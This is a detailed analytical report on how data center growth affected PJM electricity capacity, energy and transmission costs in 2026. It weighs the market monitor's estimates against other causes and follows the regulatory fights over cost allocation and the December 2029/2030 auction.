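The average energy price for the whole region can hide large local effects. Northern Virginia's data centers are close together and depend on the same power lines, so they can create a local shortage even when PJM has plenty of power elsewhere. The August slides give average prices by zone for January through July 2026:

| Zone | Main area | Day-ahead price, $/MWh | Real-time price, $/MWh |
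|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | Virginia | 92.54 | 99.79 |
| Baltimore Gas and Electric | Baltimore | 98.93 | 95.07 |
| Pepco | Washington, D.C., and nearby Maryland | 96.12 | 94.03 |
| AEP | Parts of Ohio, West Virginia and neighboring states | 60.95 | 60.27 |
| PSEG | New Jersey | 60.07 | 58.41 |
| PECO | Philadelphia | 57.62 | 55.79 |
| ComEd | Northern Illinois | 44.14 | 37.68 |

Real-time power prices in the Dominion zone were more than two and a half times those in northern Illinois. Prices were similar to Dominion's in Baltimore and Washington, which are close to Northern Virginia. When the lines into this part of the grid are full, extra demand in Virginia can raise prices in Maryland too.

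Data centers are one explanation for this pattern, but there are others. Gas was especially expensive near the East Coast during Fern, and Illinois had surplus wind power. The Chicago area also has many data centers, yet ComEd's prices were the lowest in PJM. The effect of data centers on prices depends on how much generation is nearby and how much spare capacity the transmission lines have.

The clearest link between data centers and overloaded lines appeared after the first quarter. On May 26, 2026, 230-kilovolt lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, exceeded the limits in PJM's software for several hours. These lines carry power over shorter distances than the 500-kilovolt lines that caused most of the trouble during Fern.

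Across PJM, Monitoring Analytics counted 6,403 violations on 230-kilovolt lines in the first half of 2026, up from 2,312 a year earlier. PJM had lowered the limit in 74 percent of them, compared with 95 percent at 500 kilovolts. The lowered limits cannot explain the other 1,649 violations at 230 kilovolts, four times the 411 at 500 kilovolts.

But the events of May 26 can account for only a small part of the increase. At one violation per line every five minutes, even ten lines over their limits for six hours would add 720 violations, while the increase was 4,091. The August slides do not show where the other violations occurred, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to data centers.

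The May violations also cannot explain the first-quarter rise, but they are better evidence about the high penalty costs from April through June. Data center demand is a more plausible cause of those costs than cold weather, though maintenance that takes lines or plants out of service can also raise them.

Hot weather in September brought similar problems. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) reported that transmission limits kept some generation from reaching congested zones in Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia. PJM also worked around planned outages of lines and power plants, called on customers to reduce their use, and continued to export power to neighboring grids. Conditions were hardest in the evening, when solar output fell faster than demand. Data centers keep using power through those hours.

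### Why transmission charges have hardly moved

Even if data centers had caused the whole increase in transmission costs, their share of the first-quarter rise would grow only from about 18 percent to about 20 percent.

The small increase combines two charges that moved in opposite directions. The April slides show that transmission service charges, which mainly pay for the lines in a customer's own zone, rose from $15.10 to $16.23 per MWh. Transmission enhancement charges, which spread the cost of regional grid upgrades across customers in different zones, fell from $2.66 to $2.48. The August figures show the same pattern for January through July. If customers were already paying for large new projects for data centers, the costs would most likely appear in the enhancement charge.

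Growth in electricity use also made the increase in transmission cost per MWh look smaller. Customers paid $4.01 billion for transmission in the first quarter, 8.5 percent more than a year earlier, but that cost was spread over 3.1 percent more electricity. Without the growth in use, the same bill would have been about 58 cents more per MWh. New data centers can therefore lower the average cost per MWh of existing lines, as long as they do not require expensive new ones.

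When data centers raise transmission costs, the increase appears much later. PJM first identifies an overload that it expects in a future year, and its board approves a project to prevent it. The utility then needs permits and land, and construction can take years. Customers normally start paying when the line enters service, although FERC sometimes lets utilities recover financing costs during construction. The utility charges customers each year for depreciation, operating expenses, taxes and a return on its investment, usually for several decades.

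If PJM approved $10 billion of new lines and the annual charge were 12 percent of their cost, customers would pay $1.2 billion a year once all the lines were in service. That is about $1.48 per MWh when spread over the 811 million MWh that PJM's customers used in 2025. They would pay nothing while the lines were in planning, and the charge would decline slowly as the lines depreciated.

At that rate, about $73 billion of new lines would add as much per megawatt-hour as data centers added through the capacity market in early 2026. Transmission therefore raises costs more slowly than capacity does, and probably by less. But a capacity price lasts for one delivery year, while customers can still be paying for a new line decades later, even if the data centers it was meant to serve have closed or were never built.

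## How sound is the monitor's estimate?

The monitor's estimate is good evidence of how much less capacity would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of its forecast. It is weaker evidence that data centers were the main cause of the high price, because several other changes to the same auction would also have removed a large part of the cost.

### Overlapping causes

In the small auction used earlier to explain the method, 10 MW of data centers raised the price from $100 to $270 per MW-day and accounted for 66 percent of the cost. If the data centers were still there but 10 MW of plants offering at $30 had not retired, sellers would offer 110 MW at $30 and 20 MW at $100, which is enough for the 125 MW that buyers need. The price would again be $100, and the cost would fall from $33,750 to $12,500.

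By the monitor's method, the retirements account for $21,250, or 63 percent of the cost. Adding the data centers' 66 percent brings the total to 129 percent. Reversing both the retirements and the data centers' arrival lowers the cost only to $11,500, the same as removing the data centers alone. The price reached $270 because both changes happened, and either one alone would have left it at $100.

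The monitor's reruns of the 2025/2026 auction overlap in the same way. Bowring (2024) presented the first set to a Pennsylvania House committee in *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring*, eight months before the monitor published its data center rerun. The table shows each result as a share of the auction's actual cost of $14.69 billion.

| Change to the auction | Reduction in cost, $ billion | Share of actual cost |
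|---|---|---|
| Remove all data center load | 9.33 | 63.5% |
| Credit gas plants with their winter output | 2.72 to 7.95 | 18.5% to 54.2% |
| Return to the previous way of rating plants | 4.44 | 30.2% |
| Count two plants under reliability contracts as supply | 4.29 | 29.2% |
| Add the capacity that exempt plants did not offer | 4.14 | 28.2% |
| Ignore transmission limits between zones | 1.22 | 8.3% |

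Gas plants can produce more in cold air. PJM's model put most of the risk of shortages in winter, but PJM credited the plants only with their summer output. The monitor's result is a range because the monitor did not know how far PJM's reserve requirement would fall if PJM counted the extra winter output.

PJM's previous rating method used each plant's average breakdown rate. The new one estimates how much a plant would help when the system is most at risk, and it gave most plants a lower rating. The monitor measured this effect in a version of the auction without transmission limits.

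The two plants under reliability contracts are in the Baltimore zone. These contracts pay plants to stay open past their planned retirement dates because the local grid still needs them. PJM relied on the two plants in its reliability studies but did not count them as supply in the auction. The exempt plants were mainly wind, solar, hydroelectric and storage, which at the time did not have to take part.

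The reductions add up to $26.1 billion even with the lowest figure for winter output, far more than the auction cost. The monitor warned that the results were "not strictly additive" and tested some of them together. It found that crediting winter output, counting the two contracted plants and adding the exempt capacity would together have saved $7.63 billion, less than the $11.15 billion sum of their separate savings. The combined saving is 52 percent of the auction's cost, and the calculation kept every data center in the forecast.

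The auction's cost also depends on the demand curve, including its maximum price. In February 2025, Monitoring Analytics reran the auction with 5 percent more load to test the price cap. The auction would have cost $16.1 billion with the cap, and $8.7 billion more with the higher maximum price that PJM had proposed before the agreement. That difference is almost as large as the amount data centers added to the cost of the actual auction, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the rerun assumed more load.

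The price limits also change the data center estimate. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the monitor found that without the cap, data centers would have raised costs by 278 percent for 2026/2027 and 283 percent for 2027/2028. Applying these percentages to the monitor's totals for those auctions without the limits gives effects of about $14.2 billion and $19.5 billion, compared with published estimates of $7.27 billion and $6.50 billion, which include the limits. The uncapped results are also higher than the rough figures of $10.4 billion and $16.4 billion given earlier, which relied on auctions that still had a price floor for the cost without data centers.

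The monitor's explanation of the 2025/2026 price has changed. In August 2024 it wrote that the extreme prices were "not primarily a result of the fundamentals", meaning supply and demand. It blamed the new rating method and the plants that had not been offered. By June 2025 it was calling data center growth the primary reason for conditions in the capacity market. Both explanations are based on real effects, but rerunning the auction with one change at a time cannot show which cause mattered most.

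Later auctions support the monitor's newer explanation more strongly. PJM ended the exemption for wind, solar and storage in 2025, so it no longer affected prices in the same way. Prices still reached the cap in all three auctions that had one, and the shortage grew along with forecast data center load.

PJM (2024) accepted the simulation results from the monitor's first set of reruns but disputed the conclusions. It argued that when supply is tight, even small changes can have "outsized impacts on clearing prices". The same caution applies to the data center estimate, which the monitor had not yet published when PJM replied.

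The monitor's 2024 reruns made PJM's rules look expensive, but in PJM's own rerun the same rules saved money compared with the monitor's earlier advice. In 2023 the monitor had recommended that PJM stop counting demand response and imported capacity as supply. PJM calculated that if it had followed that advice and kept its old rating method, the 2025/2026 auction would have cost $20.8 billion, 42 percent more than it did.

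### Would the same plants have been available?

The monitor assumes that without data centers, sellers would have offered the same plants at the same prices. But over time, prices affect which plants exist. According to pv magazine's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, an industry statement on the 2026/2027 auction, supply was tight after "years of artificially low prices that discouraged development". If so, prices without data centers might have been lower for a while, then risen again because there were fewer plants.

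In its analysis of the 2025/2026 auction, the monitor acknowledged that capacity "may be expected to retire" if it cannot find a buyer or earn enough elsewhere.

Some owners responded to the high price. After PJM published the 2025/2026 auction results, they withdrew plans to retire 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 MW, the American Public Power Association reported. Without data centers, the price would have risen less and some of those units might have closed. The monitor's estimates for later auctions are therefore probably somewhat too high.

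The problem is much smaller for the 2025/2026 auction, which set the capacity price for early 2026. Sellers submitted their offers before they knew how high the price would be, and PJM noted in its 2024 reply that various projections had been lower than the result.

The price without data centers also would not have been low enough to force many closures. Lahvis and colleagues report that including data centers increased the capacity bought by 1.7 percent, so PJM would have bought about 133,400 MW without them, at an average price of roughly $110 per MW-day. That is close to $116.30, the average Monitoring Analytics gives for all earlier base auctions.

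The higher price secured little extra capacity in the short run. The monitor estimated that data centers raised the cost by $9.33 billion, while PJM bought only about 2,300 MW more. Most of the extra money went to plants that would have been accepted at the lower price.

For 2026/2027, removing data centers would have turned a small shortage into a surplus of about 11,000 MW. Most of that surplus would have remained even if the 1,100 MW of plants that had canceled their retirements had retired after all, so the correction to the monitor's estimate is probably modest. The correction could be large over a decade, because if developers can build freely, new plants keep the price near the cost of building them. Data centers would then account for a share of the cost closer to their share of the load.

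The monitor's estimate could also be somewhat too high or too low if the monitor kept the reserve percentage fixed. PJM criticized the rerun with winter ratings because a change in supply can move the risk of shortages from one season to another, which changes the reserve PJM needs. Removing a load that runs around the clock could also shift that risk and change the reserve.

### Why single out data centers?

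An auction treats every megawatt of demand alike. Removing 10 MW of homes from the small auction would lower the price to $100 and the cost to $11,500, just as removing the data centers did. By the same method, those homes would also account for 66 percent of the cost. The rerun measures the effect of data centers, but choosing to test them rather than another group requires a separate reason.

The main reason for singling out data centers is their growth. PJM attributes about 30 of the 32 gigawatts (GW) of peak load growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centers, according to Lahvis and colleagues. That is a good reason to test the effect of new data centers, but a weaker one for leaving those already running out of the calculation, because they had been using power alongside PJM's other customers and had helped pay for existing plants.

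The monitor also reran the 2025/2026 auction with existing data center load left in. Kelly-Detwiler (2025) quoted the result in *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem*, a column for the trade publication RTO Insider. Forecast data center load raised the cost by 115 percent, which works out to about $7.9 billion, compared with $9.33 billion for all data centers.

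Using the smaller amount lowers the estimated data center effect in the first quarter of 2026 from $10.79 to about $9.10 per MWh, and its share of the rise in total cost from 18 to about 15 percent. The smaller figure is better for explaining a year-over-year rise, because data centers that were already running had also added to demand the year before.

The monitor's other reason is how quickly data centers tightened the market. It concedes that supply and demand might eventually have become tight without them, but says in the passage Kelly-Detwiler quotes that the "trajectory was relatively slow", so investors would have had more time to respond. That is plausible, since data centers can open sooner than the power plants they need. But the $9.33 billion estimate comes from comparing two versions of one auction, in which nobody has time to build anything, so it does not measure the value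 of extra time.

### How accurate is the forecast?

Most of the data center load in PJM's auctions did not exist when PJM held them, and consumer advocates doubt that all of it will ever exist. In comments on PJM's 2026 forecast, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) criticized the "widely varying standards" that utilities use to decide which data center projects to report. Even where a utility seemed more careful, outsiders could not see important details of its thresholds.

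Double counting is a particular risk. A developer looking for the fastest connection may ask several utilities for power but build at only one site. Each request looks credible, and no utility can easily tell that others have received requests for the same project. Kelly-Detwiler cites a former Google executive's estimate that developers may file five to ten requests for every data center they build. He also writes that PJM made only minimal cuts to the figures utilities submitted for its 2025 forecast.

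The estimate of five to ten times applies to requests, however, and utilities do not pass every request to PJM. A better test is to compare the forecast with the load that arrived. PJM has done this for summer 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues give the results for large loads by zone:

| Zone | Actual large load compared with forecast |
|---|---|
| ComEd, northern Illinois | 14% higher |
| Dominion, mostly Virginia | 12% higher |
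| AEP, parts of Ohio, West Virginia and neighboring states | 2% lower |
| PSEG, New Jersey | 12% lower |
| Three zones in Pennsylvania, Ohio and nearby states | None of the forecast load appeared |

The forecast was too low in two zones with many data centers, including the one with the world's largest cluster, and badly wrong in three others. These results do not support the idea that the load for 2025 was mostly imaginary, but they are little help in judging the much larger amounts that PJM expects in 2027 and 2028.

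PJM's forecast revisions also show no consistent bias. Six months after the 2025/2026 auction, PJM raised its peak forecast for that year from 153,883 to 154,534 MW, according to Monitoring Analytics. In January 2026 it forecast slightly lower peak load than it had a year earlier, but raised expected growth over the next 20 years from 2.0 to 2.4 percent a year.

The 2027/2028 auction was 6,517 MW short of the requirement, and each megawatt of forecast load added 0.926 MW to that requirement. PJM would have had to overstate the load by about 7,000 MW to create the whole shortage, which is more than half of the 13,018 MW of new data center load in the forecast. A smaller error would probably have left the price at the cap.

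If the forecast data center load never arrived, the monitor's figure would stay the same, but the explanation would change. Customers would have paid more because of a mistake by PJM, the utilities or the developers, not because data centers needed scarce capacity, and the phrase "caused by data centers" would be misleading.

Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, has prepared an independent data center forecast for PJM covering 2027 to 2047. It combines information about individual projects with an analysis of the wider market, and it estimates the uncertainty. The forecast came too late to be used in the auctions covered by the monitor's estimates.

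### The slow growth of supply

A sudden increase in demand raises the price much less if new supply arrives quickly, so many critics see slow supply as the deeper cause. In a July 2025 letter quoted by Kelly-Detwiler, nine governors from PJM's region blamed PJM for its "multiyear inability to efficiently connect new resources".

PJM's figures support part of the argument for 2025/2026. In its 2024 reply to the monitor, PJM compared supply and demand in that auction with the auction before it. The figures make it possible to estimate how much each change reduced the spare capacity on offer:

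| Change from 2024/2025 to 2025/2026 | Loss of spare capacity, MW |
|---|---|
| Less capacity available | 5,050 |
| Higher reserve percentage under the old rules | 4,260 |
| Growth in forecast peak load | 3,530 |
| New rules for modeling risk and rating plants | 2,700 |
| Total | 15,540 |

The calculation assumes that utilities with their own capacity arrangements had exactly as much as they needed. The last change is PJM's own estimate.

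Forecast peak load from all customers rose by only 3,243 MW between the two auctions, which explains less than a quarter of the lost spare capacity. Lower supply and a larger reserve requirement explain more. The monitor's rerun removes 7,927 MW of data center load, including load that already existed. It shows that the price would have been much lower without data centers, but not that new data centers caused most of that loss in spare capacity.

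In the next two auctions, demand played a larger part, as forecast data center load outgrew new supply.

PJM had to investigate why it fell so far short of its target in the 2027/2028 auction. According to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the main cause was demand, followed by several obstacles to supply. Plants with about 54 GW of capacity closed between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced much of the old coal capacity, and reserves remained comfortable while demand was flat. But the region had used up its surplus by the time data center growth accelerated.

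New plants could not open quickly enough to replace it. Most projects due to open by June 2027 had applied for a grid connection between 2015 and 2021, so their developers planned them before capacity prices rose. A data center can open in two or three years, but Lahvis and colleagues, in their investigation for New Jersey's utility regulator, cite a study that found gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying for a connection and getting an agreement.

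PJM says it has fixed much of this problem by studying projects in groups and giving priority to those that are ready. It points to projects that have permission to connect but remain unbuilt, whose capacity PJM (2025) put at more than 46 GW in July 2025. Since 2020, developers have also canceled signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants.

These figures show that a faster queue alone would not have solved the problem, but they do not clear PJM of responsibility. PJM acknowledges that its old process was a primary source of delay, and PJM was using it during the years when developers would have had to start work on plants for the recent auctions. A developer's costs or financing may also change while it waits years for a connection.

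Developers also face delays outside PJM's control. By PJM's count, permitting accounted for 29 percent of the reasons for changes to construction schedules between 2023 and 2025. The wait for gas turbines and large transformers has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. Even PJM's normal practice of holding auctions three years ahead may now leave too little time to build a new gas plant. The 2025/2026 auction took place less than a year ahead, so its high price could keep old plants open but could not bring in plants that weren't already under construction.

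Gas plants have also become more expensive to build. Lahvis and colleagues report costs of $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for efficient plants due in 2026 and 2027, but by early 2026 some estimates for new projects had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt. Worldwide turbine orders totaled 110 GW at the end of 2025, while manufacturers could produce only 60 to 70 GW.

Data centers contribute to this shortage too, because their demand for electricity has increased turbine orders around the world. Coal plant closures and Middle Eastern countries switching from oil to gas have also added to the orders. Slow supply and data center growth are therefore not fully separate causes. An estimate that removes data centers from PJM's forecast but leaves turbine costs and plant offers unchanged omits this connection, so the long-run effect of data centers could be larger than the monitor's figure.

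Investors also have reason to be cautious. The rules of PJM's capacity market have changed repeatedly, a capacity price lasts only one year, and data center demand may turn out lower than expected. Lahvis and colleagues report that, according to the monitor, 96.3 percent of the unfinished capacity accepted in three recent auctions depended mainly on market revenue. Developers of those plants would bear much of the loss if prices fell.

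Power producers blame political intervention for some of this uncertainty, and PJM counts the price cap among the causes of its shortage. The cap's direct effect was limited, since offers above it in the 2027/2028 auction totaled 809.6 MW, about 12 percent of the shortage. The cap may also have discouraged some projects or encouraged owners to sell capacity to neighboring regions, but those effects are harder to measure.

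PJM and New Jersey's investigators have different responsibilities, but both largely agree with the monitor about demand. PJM calls the shortage "primarily a denominator problem", meaning that the load forecast grew too fast. Lahvis and colleagues call data centers the main driver of the current risk of shortages. They also conclude that one-year price signals are not enough to attract the plants PJM needs.

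The monitor's $9.33 billion is a reasonable estimate of how much less buyers would have paid for capacity in 2025/2026 without data center load. The estimate would be the same whether spare capacity had disappeared because PJM processed applications too slowly, a county refused a permit, or a developer abandoned an approved plant. Assigning blame requires judging what each of them should have done and whether existing customers have a stronger claim than new ones to the power plants already built.

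## Who pays, and what does the monitor want changed?

PJM bills each supplier for capacity according to its customers' share of peak demand. Data centers in Virginia can therefore raise costs for a supplier in New Jersey that serves none.

### How the costs reach retail bills

New Jersey households can choose their electricity supplier. Lahvis and colleagues explain that if a household doesn't choose one, the local utility buys its power from companies that win an auction supervised by the state's utility regulator.

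Contracts for this default service can delay the effect of wholesale prices on customers' bills. Suppose a utility buys a third of its supply each year under three-year contracts, and the cost of new contracts rises from $80 to $110 per MWh. Its customers pay an average of $90 in the first year, $100 in the second and $110 in the third. A fall in prices would take just as long to reach them.

Higher capacity prices contributed to the 17 to 20 percent rise in New Jersey's average bills in 2025. Utility Dive reported that FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, expected the 2025/2026 auction to cause increases of 11 to 20 percent for the year from June 2025. Neither figure isolates the effect of data centers.

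Data centers added about $10.79 per MWh to capacity costs in the first quarter of 2026, so a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay roughly $7.50 extra a month once its supplier had passed on the full amount. A household that uses most of its power on hot afternoons would pay more, because PJM charges for capacity by peak demand.

The effect also differs between states. New Jersey relies on PJM's markets for its power, so its customers are fully exposed to market prices. The state has 10 to 12 percent of PJM's peak load but, according to Lahvis and colleagues, a much smaller share of the expected growth in large loads. If the monitor's $9.33 billion estimate for 2025/2026 were divided among states by peak load, New Jersey's share would be about $1 billion.

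In Virginia and West Virginia, by contrast, the largest utilities own many of their power plants. A high capacity price raises those plants' revenue as well as the utilities' costs, and state regulators can use that revenue to hold down bills.

The dispute over who should pay also extends to transmission. In a complaint to FERC, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's households, estimated that new lines would add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years and argued that data centers had created the need for the lines.

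### Charges that customers already owe

In May 2026 the monitor called the effects on customers "not reversible". The auctions held so far fix capacity prices through May 2029.

The monitor estimates that data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four base auctions. Customers will have paid about $13.6 billion of that by the end of December 2026 and will owe the other $15.8 billion between January 2027 and May 2029. If developers cancel some of the data centers in the forecast, PJM can sell the surplus capacity in its smaller follow-up auctions, but customers would get back only what other buyers paid for it.

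A change in the rules can therefore lower capacity prices only from the 2029/2030 delivery year onward, starting with the December auction.

### The monitor's remedy

The monitor wants new data centers to bring their own new power plants. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (June 30, 2026), a new data center could sign a contract directly with the developer of a new plant or find one through a separate auction. Without a plant, it would have to accept that PJM could cut it off when power was short.

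The proposal would have kept data centers not running by June 1, 2026, out of the base auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. Ordinary demand from homes and businesses would have stayed in. PJM held the 2028/2029 auction in July with forecast data centers still included.

The small auction used earlier shows how this remedy follows from the monitor's estimate. In that auction, 10 MW of data centers raise the price from $100 to $270 per MW-day. At the higher price, the other buyers pay $31,050 a day and the data centers pay $2,700.

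Now suppose the data centers contract with a new 10 MW plant that needs $270 per MW-day. The plant has to offer its capacity at zero, and the data centers have to buy the same amount. This added supply and demand cancel out, so the remaining 115 MW of demand sets the price at $100 per MW-day, and the other buyers pay $11,500 a day. The data centers still pay $2,700 a day, because they add $170 per MW-day to the $100 that their plant receives from the auction.

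The other buyers save $19,550 a day at no extra cost to the data centers. The money comes from the owners of existing plants, whose revenue falls from $33,750 to $11,500. In PJM, data centers would probably pay more than they do now, since a new plant is likely to cost more than the capped auction price.

The separate auction would work as follows:

1. Each data center of at least 5 MW states how much capacity it needs, and PJM adds reserves. Neither PJM nor the utilities forecast the demand.
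2. Developers offer new plants only. Upgrades to existing plants do not count, and neither do payments to customers for using less.
3. The auction sets one price, or several if the lines between areas are full.
4. An algorithm matches plants with data centers in the same area, using as few contracts as possible.
5. Each pair signs a 15-year contract that covers what happens if either side withdraws.

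A plant's output would also have to follow the data center's use hour by hour. Solar panels alone would not qualify, but solar panels with batteries could.

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026), published in April, applied the rules directly to data centers. By June, the monitor's proposal placed the legal obligation on the suppliers serving them, which would have to show that each data center had a qualifying contract. The monitor argues that the later version avoids a conflict between federal and state authority.

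The monitor's remedy would remove somewhat less load from the common auction than its estimate of data centers' effect does, because existing data centers would stay in the auction. That may make little difference to the price, since data center load above the level already in PJM's records accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion effect for 2027/2028.

A greater difficulty is that a data center can open years before a new gas plant, so many data centers would have to accept power interruptions in the meantime. The requirement to match each plant with nearby data centers could also make supply more expensive than if all customers shared the same plants. In return, other customers would carry none of the risk that a data center closes or never opens.

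The monitor has also asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers "only when they can be served reliably", in a complaint that was pending by December 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel reported that separate coalitions of data centers and generators asked FERC to dismiss what appears to be the same complaint.

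### The price cap

The price cap protects customers but does not determine which of them should pay. On April 28, 2026, FERC extended the cap and floor to the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. It found that prices within these limits would still signal a need for new plants, according to *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), an article on Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's energy blog.

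Consumer advocates supported the extension. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, argued in *Capacity market price cap still needed to protect customers from paying windfalls* that obstacles to building new plants kept them from competing with existing ones, so higher prices would mostly enrich the owners of existing plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, that only 7 percent of $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply.

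Pennsylvania's government estimated that the cap would save customers $18 billion over its first two delivery years and $27 billion over the next two. The first figure looks high, because the monitor's reruns of the auctions for the first two years without the price limits imply savings of about $13 billion.

Opponents of the cap argue that prices should rise when supply is short, so that investors build. Lahvis and colleagues cite the consultancy Brattle's estimates of what a new gas plant would need from the capacity market in 2028, on top of its earnings from selling energy. The lower estimates run from under $200 to just over $350 per MW-day, and the higher ones from almost $400 to more than $500. If the higher estimates are right, a price of about $325 is too low to pay for a new plant.

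The cap also lowers what data centers pay for their own capacity. The auction still divides the cost among all customers, and the shortage remains.

### PJM's plans and the federal decisions

On January 16, 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on principles for PJM. They wanted it to offer new power plants guaranteed revenue for up to 15 years and to charge the cost to electricity suppliers of data centers that had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to power interruptions. The states promised to shield households from those costs.

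PJM's board announced its own plan the same day in a letter to members (PJM, 2026). The plan would connect data centers to the grid faster if they brought new generation and subject them to interruptions if they did not. It also included a special purchase of new capacity, known as the reliability backstop.

On March 4, large data center companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for the new power infrastructure they need.

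The companies and utilities then jointly proposed a backstop. Suppliers would have submitted bids for the capacity their new large customers needed, and those bids would have determined how much PJM bought. It was the only proposal to win the required two-thirds vote of PJM's members, according to Lahvis and colleagues. PJM's board chose a different design on July 27 and filed it with FERC on July 31.

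The table compares the board's design with the monitor's.

| | Monitor's separate auction | PJM's backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to buy | What individual data centers request, plus reserves | The 6,831 MW shortage from the 2028/2029 auction, minus new supply that data centers secure elsewhere |
| Length of commitment | 15 years | Up to 15 years |
| Who pays | The data center in each contract | Suppliers in each zone, based on the zone's forecast load growth from 2026 to 2028 |
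| If a data center never opens | The two parties to the contract bear the loss | Suppliers in the zone still pay, and may pass the cost on to other customers |

One practical advantage of PJM's design was that buying for the whole region would let construction start before each new plant had a data center to pay for it. PJM would accept an average price of up to $555 per MW-day, according to the American Public Power Association. At that price, all 6,831 MW would cost almost $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting anything the plants earned in the regular capacity auctions.

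But PJM could assign the cost only to suppliers. Each state would have to make rules directing it to data centers, and without them PJM would divide it by peak load, so households would pay too. Under the board's decision (PJM, 2026), each zone's share would also stay fixed for all 15 years, so a zone whose forecast proved too high would keep paying for data centers that never arrived. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM acknowledged the plan depended on state action.

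According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, consumer advocates from several states protested to FERC that 15-year commitments were unnecessary for a short-term problem and that the offers would not reflect competitive prices. Maryland's advocate also asked the state's utility regulator to protect customers before PJM completed the purchase (Inside Climate News, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

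On September 29, FERC accepted the backstop plan but suspended it for five months. It asked for written arguments on how to divide the costs, when utilities could leave the program and what financial guarantees suppliers should provide. It also encouraged PJM to file a new plan, Troutman Energy Report noted. PJM, which had planned to start taking offers the next day, postponed the auction. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

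PJM's plan for interruptions fared worse. New large loads starting after June 1, 2027, could have connected without bringing new capacity, but PJM would have cut them off before using its other emergency measures. PJM also proposed to leave some of this load out of the base auctions from 2029/2030 onward. In a letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) said this meant growth beyond the 2028/2029 forecast, so the 21,470 MW of data center load already in that forecast would have stayed in the auctions.

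In June, PJM had opposed leaving any data center demand out of the capacity auction. It argued that data centers would then get mostly reliable service without paying for capacity, and that lower prices would discourage new power plants. In its July plan, PJM addressed part of that objection by requiring data centers that leave the auction to accept interruptions.

FERC rejected most of the interruption plan about ten days after its backstop decision. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported that FERC kept two small parts.

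That decision also matters for the monitor's remedy, which would treat new data centers differently from other customers. Putting the obligation on suppliers may answer the objection about state authority, but it would not by itself answer a claim of discrimination.

### The dispute over the December auction

Consumer advocates had begun questioning the forecast for the 2029/2030 auction before FERC ruled. In an August 28 letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, asked PJM to leave room for a lower forecast. It pointed out that Exelon, which owns several large utilities in the region, had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 to 11 gigawatts.

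Mills (2026), writing as PJM's chief executive, replied on September 1 that a change would not affect customers' bills because demand would have to fall substantially before the auction price dropped below the cap.

The previous auction supports that argument when the corrections are small, because PJM would have had to remove about 7,300 MW from its 2028/2029 forecast just to eliminate the shortage. Exelon's reduction is almost that large, but it covers projects that may open over many years.

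Removing all forecast growth in data center load from the 2028/2029 auction would take out 16,436 MW, more than twice the amount needed to end the shortage.

Exelon wants PJM to hold its auctions shortly before the delivery year. On November 5, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026) reported that the company had asked FERC to order such a "prompt" auction. PJM would then know much better which data centers were about to open, but the auction would come too late to attract a plant that developers had not already started to build.

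On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the December auction. The monitor also wanted a delay until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast, Howland reported. PJM's board refused the following week. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a late postponement would disrupt the market. She also pointed to the price cap and warned that removing the data centers' demand could weaken reliability, according to Focal News.

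The warning about reliability has some merit, because if PJM took data centers out of the auction and they opened anyway, PJM might not have bought enough capacity for everyone. Both the monitor's remedy and PJM's July plan addressed that risk by requiring new supply or interruptions, but neither was in place.

The argument about disruption is weaker. In October 2024, less than two months before its next base auction was due to start, PJM itself asked FERC to delay that auction and the following two by about six months each. The advocates also noted that the 2029/2030 delivery year was two and a half years away, and that PJM had held recent auctions much closer to the year they covered.

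Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to FERC on November 27. They asked for a separate auction for data center demand and warned that FERC might be unable to order a rerun or refunds after the December auction. PJM answered on November 30 that a separate auction was a "sweeping change" FERC could not reasonably consider in an emergency proceeding.

If the 2029/2030 auction resembles the one before it, including data centers will add about $6 billion to its cost. In early December, the request was before FERC and the auction was still scheduled for December 9.
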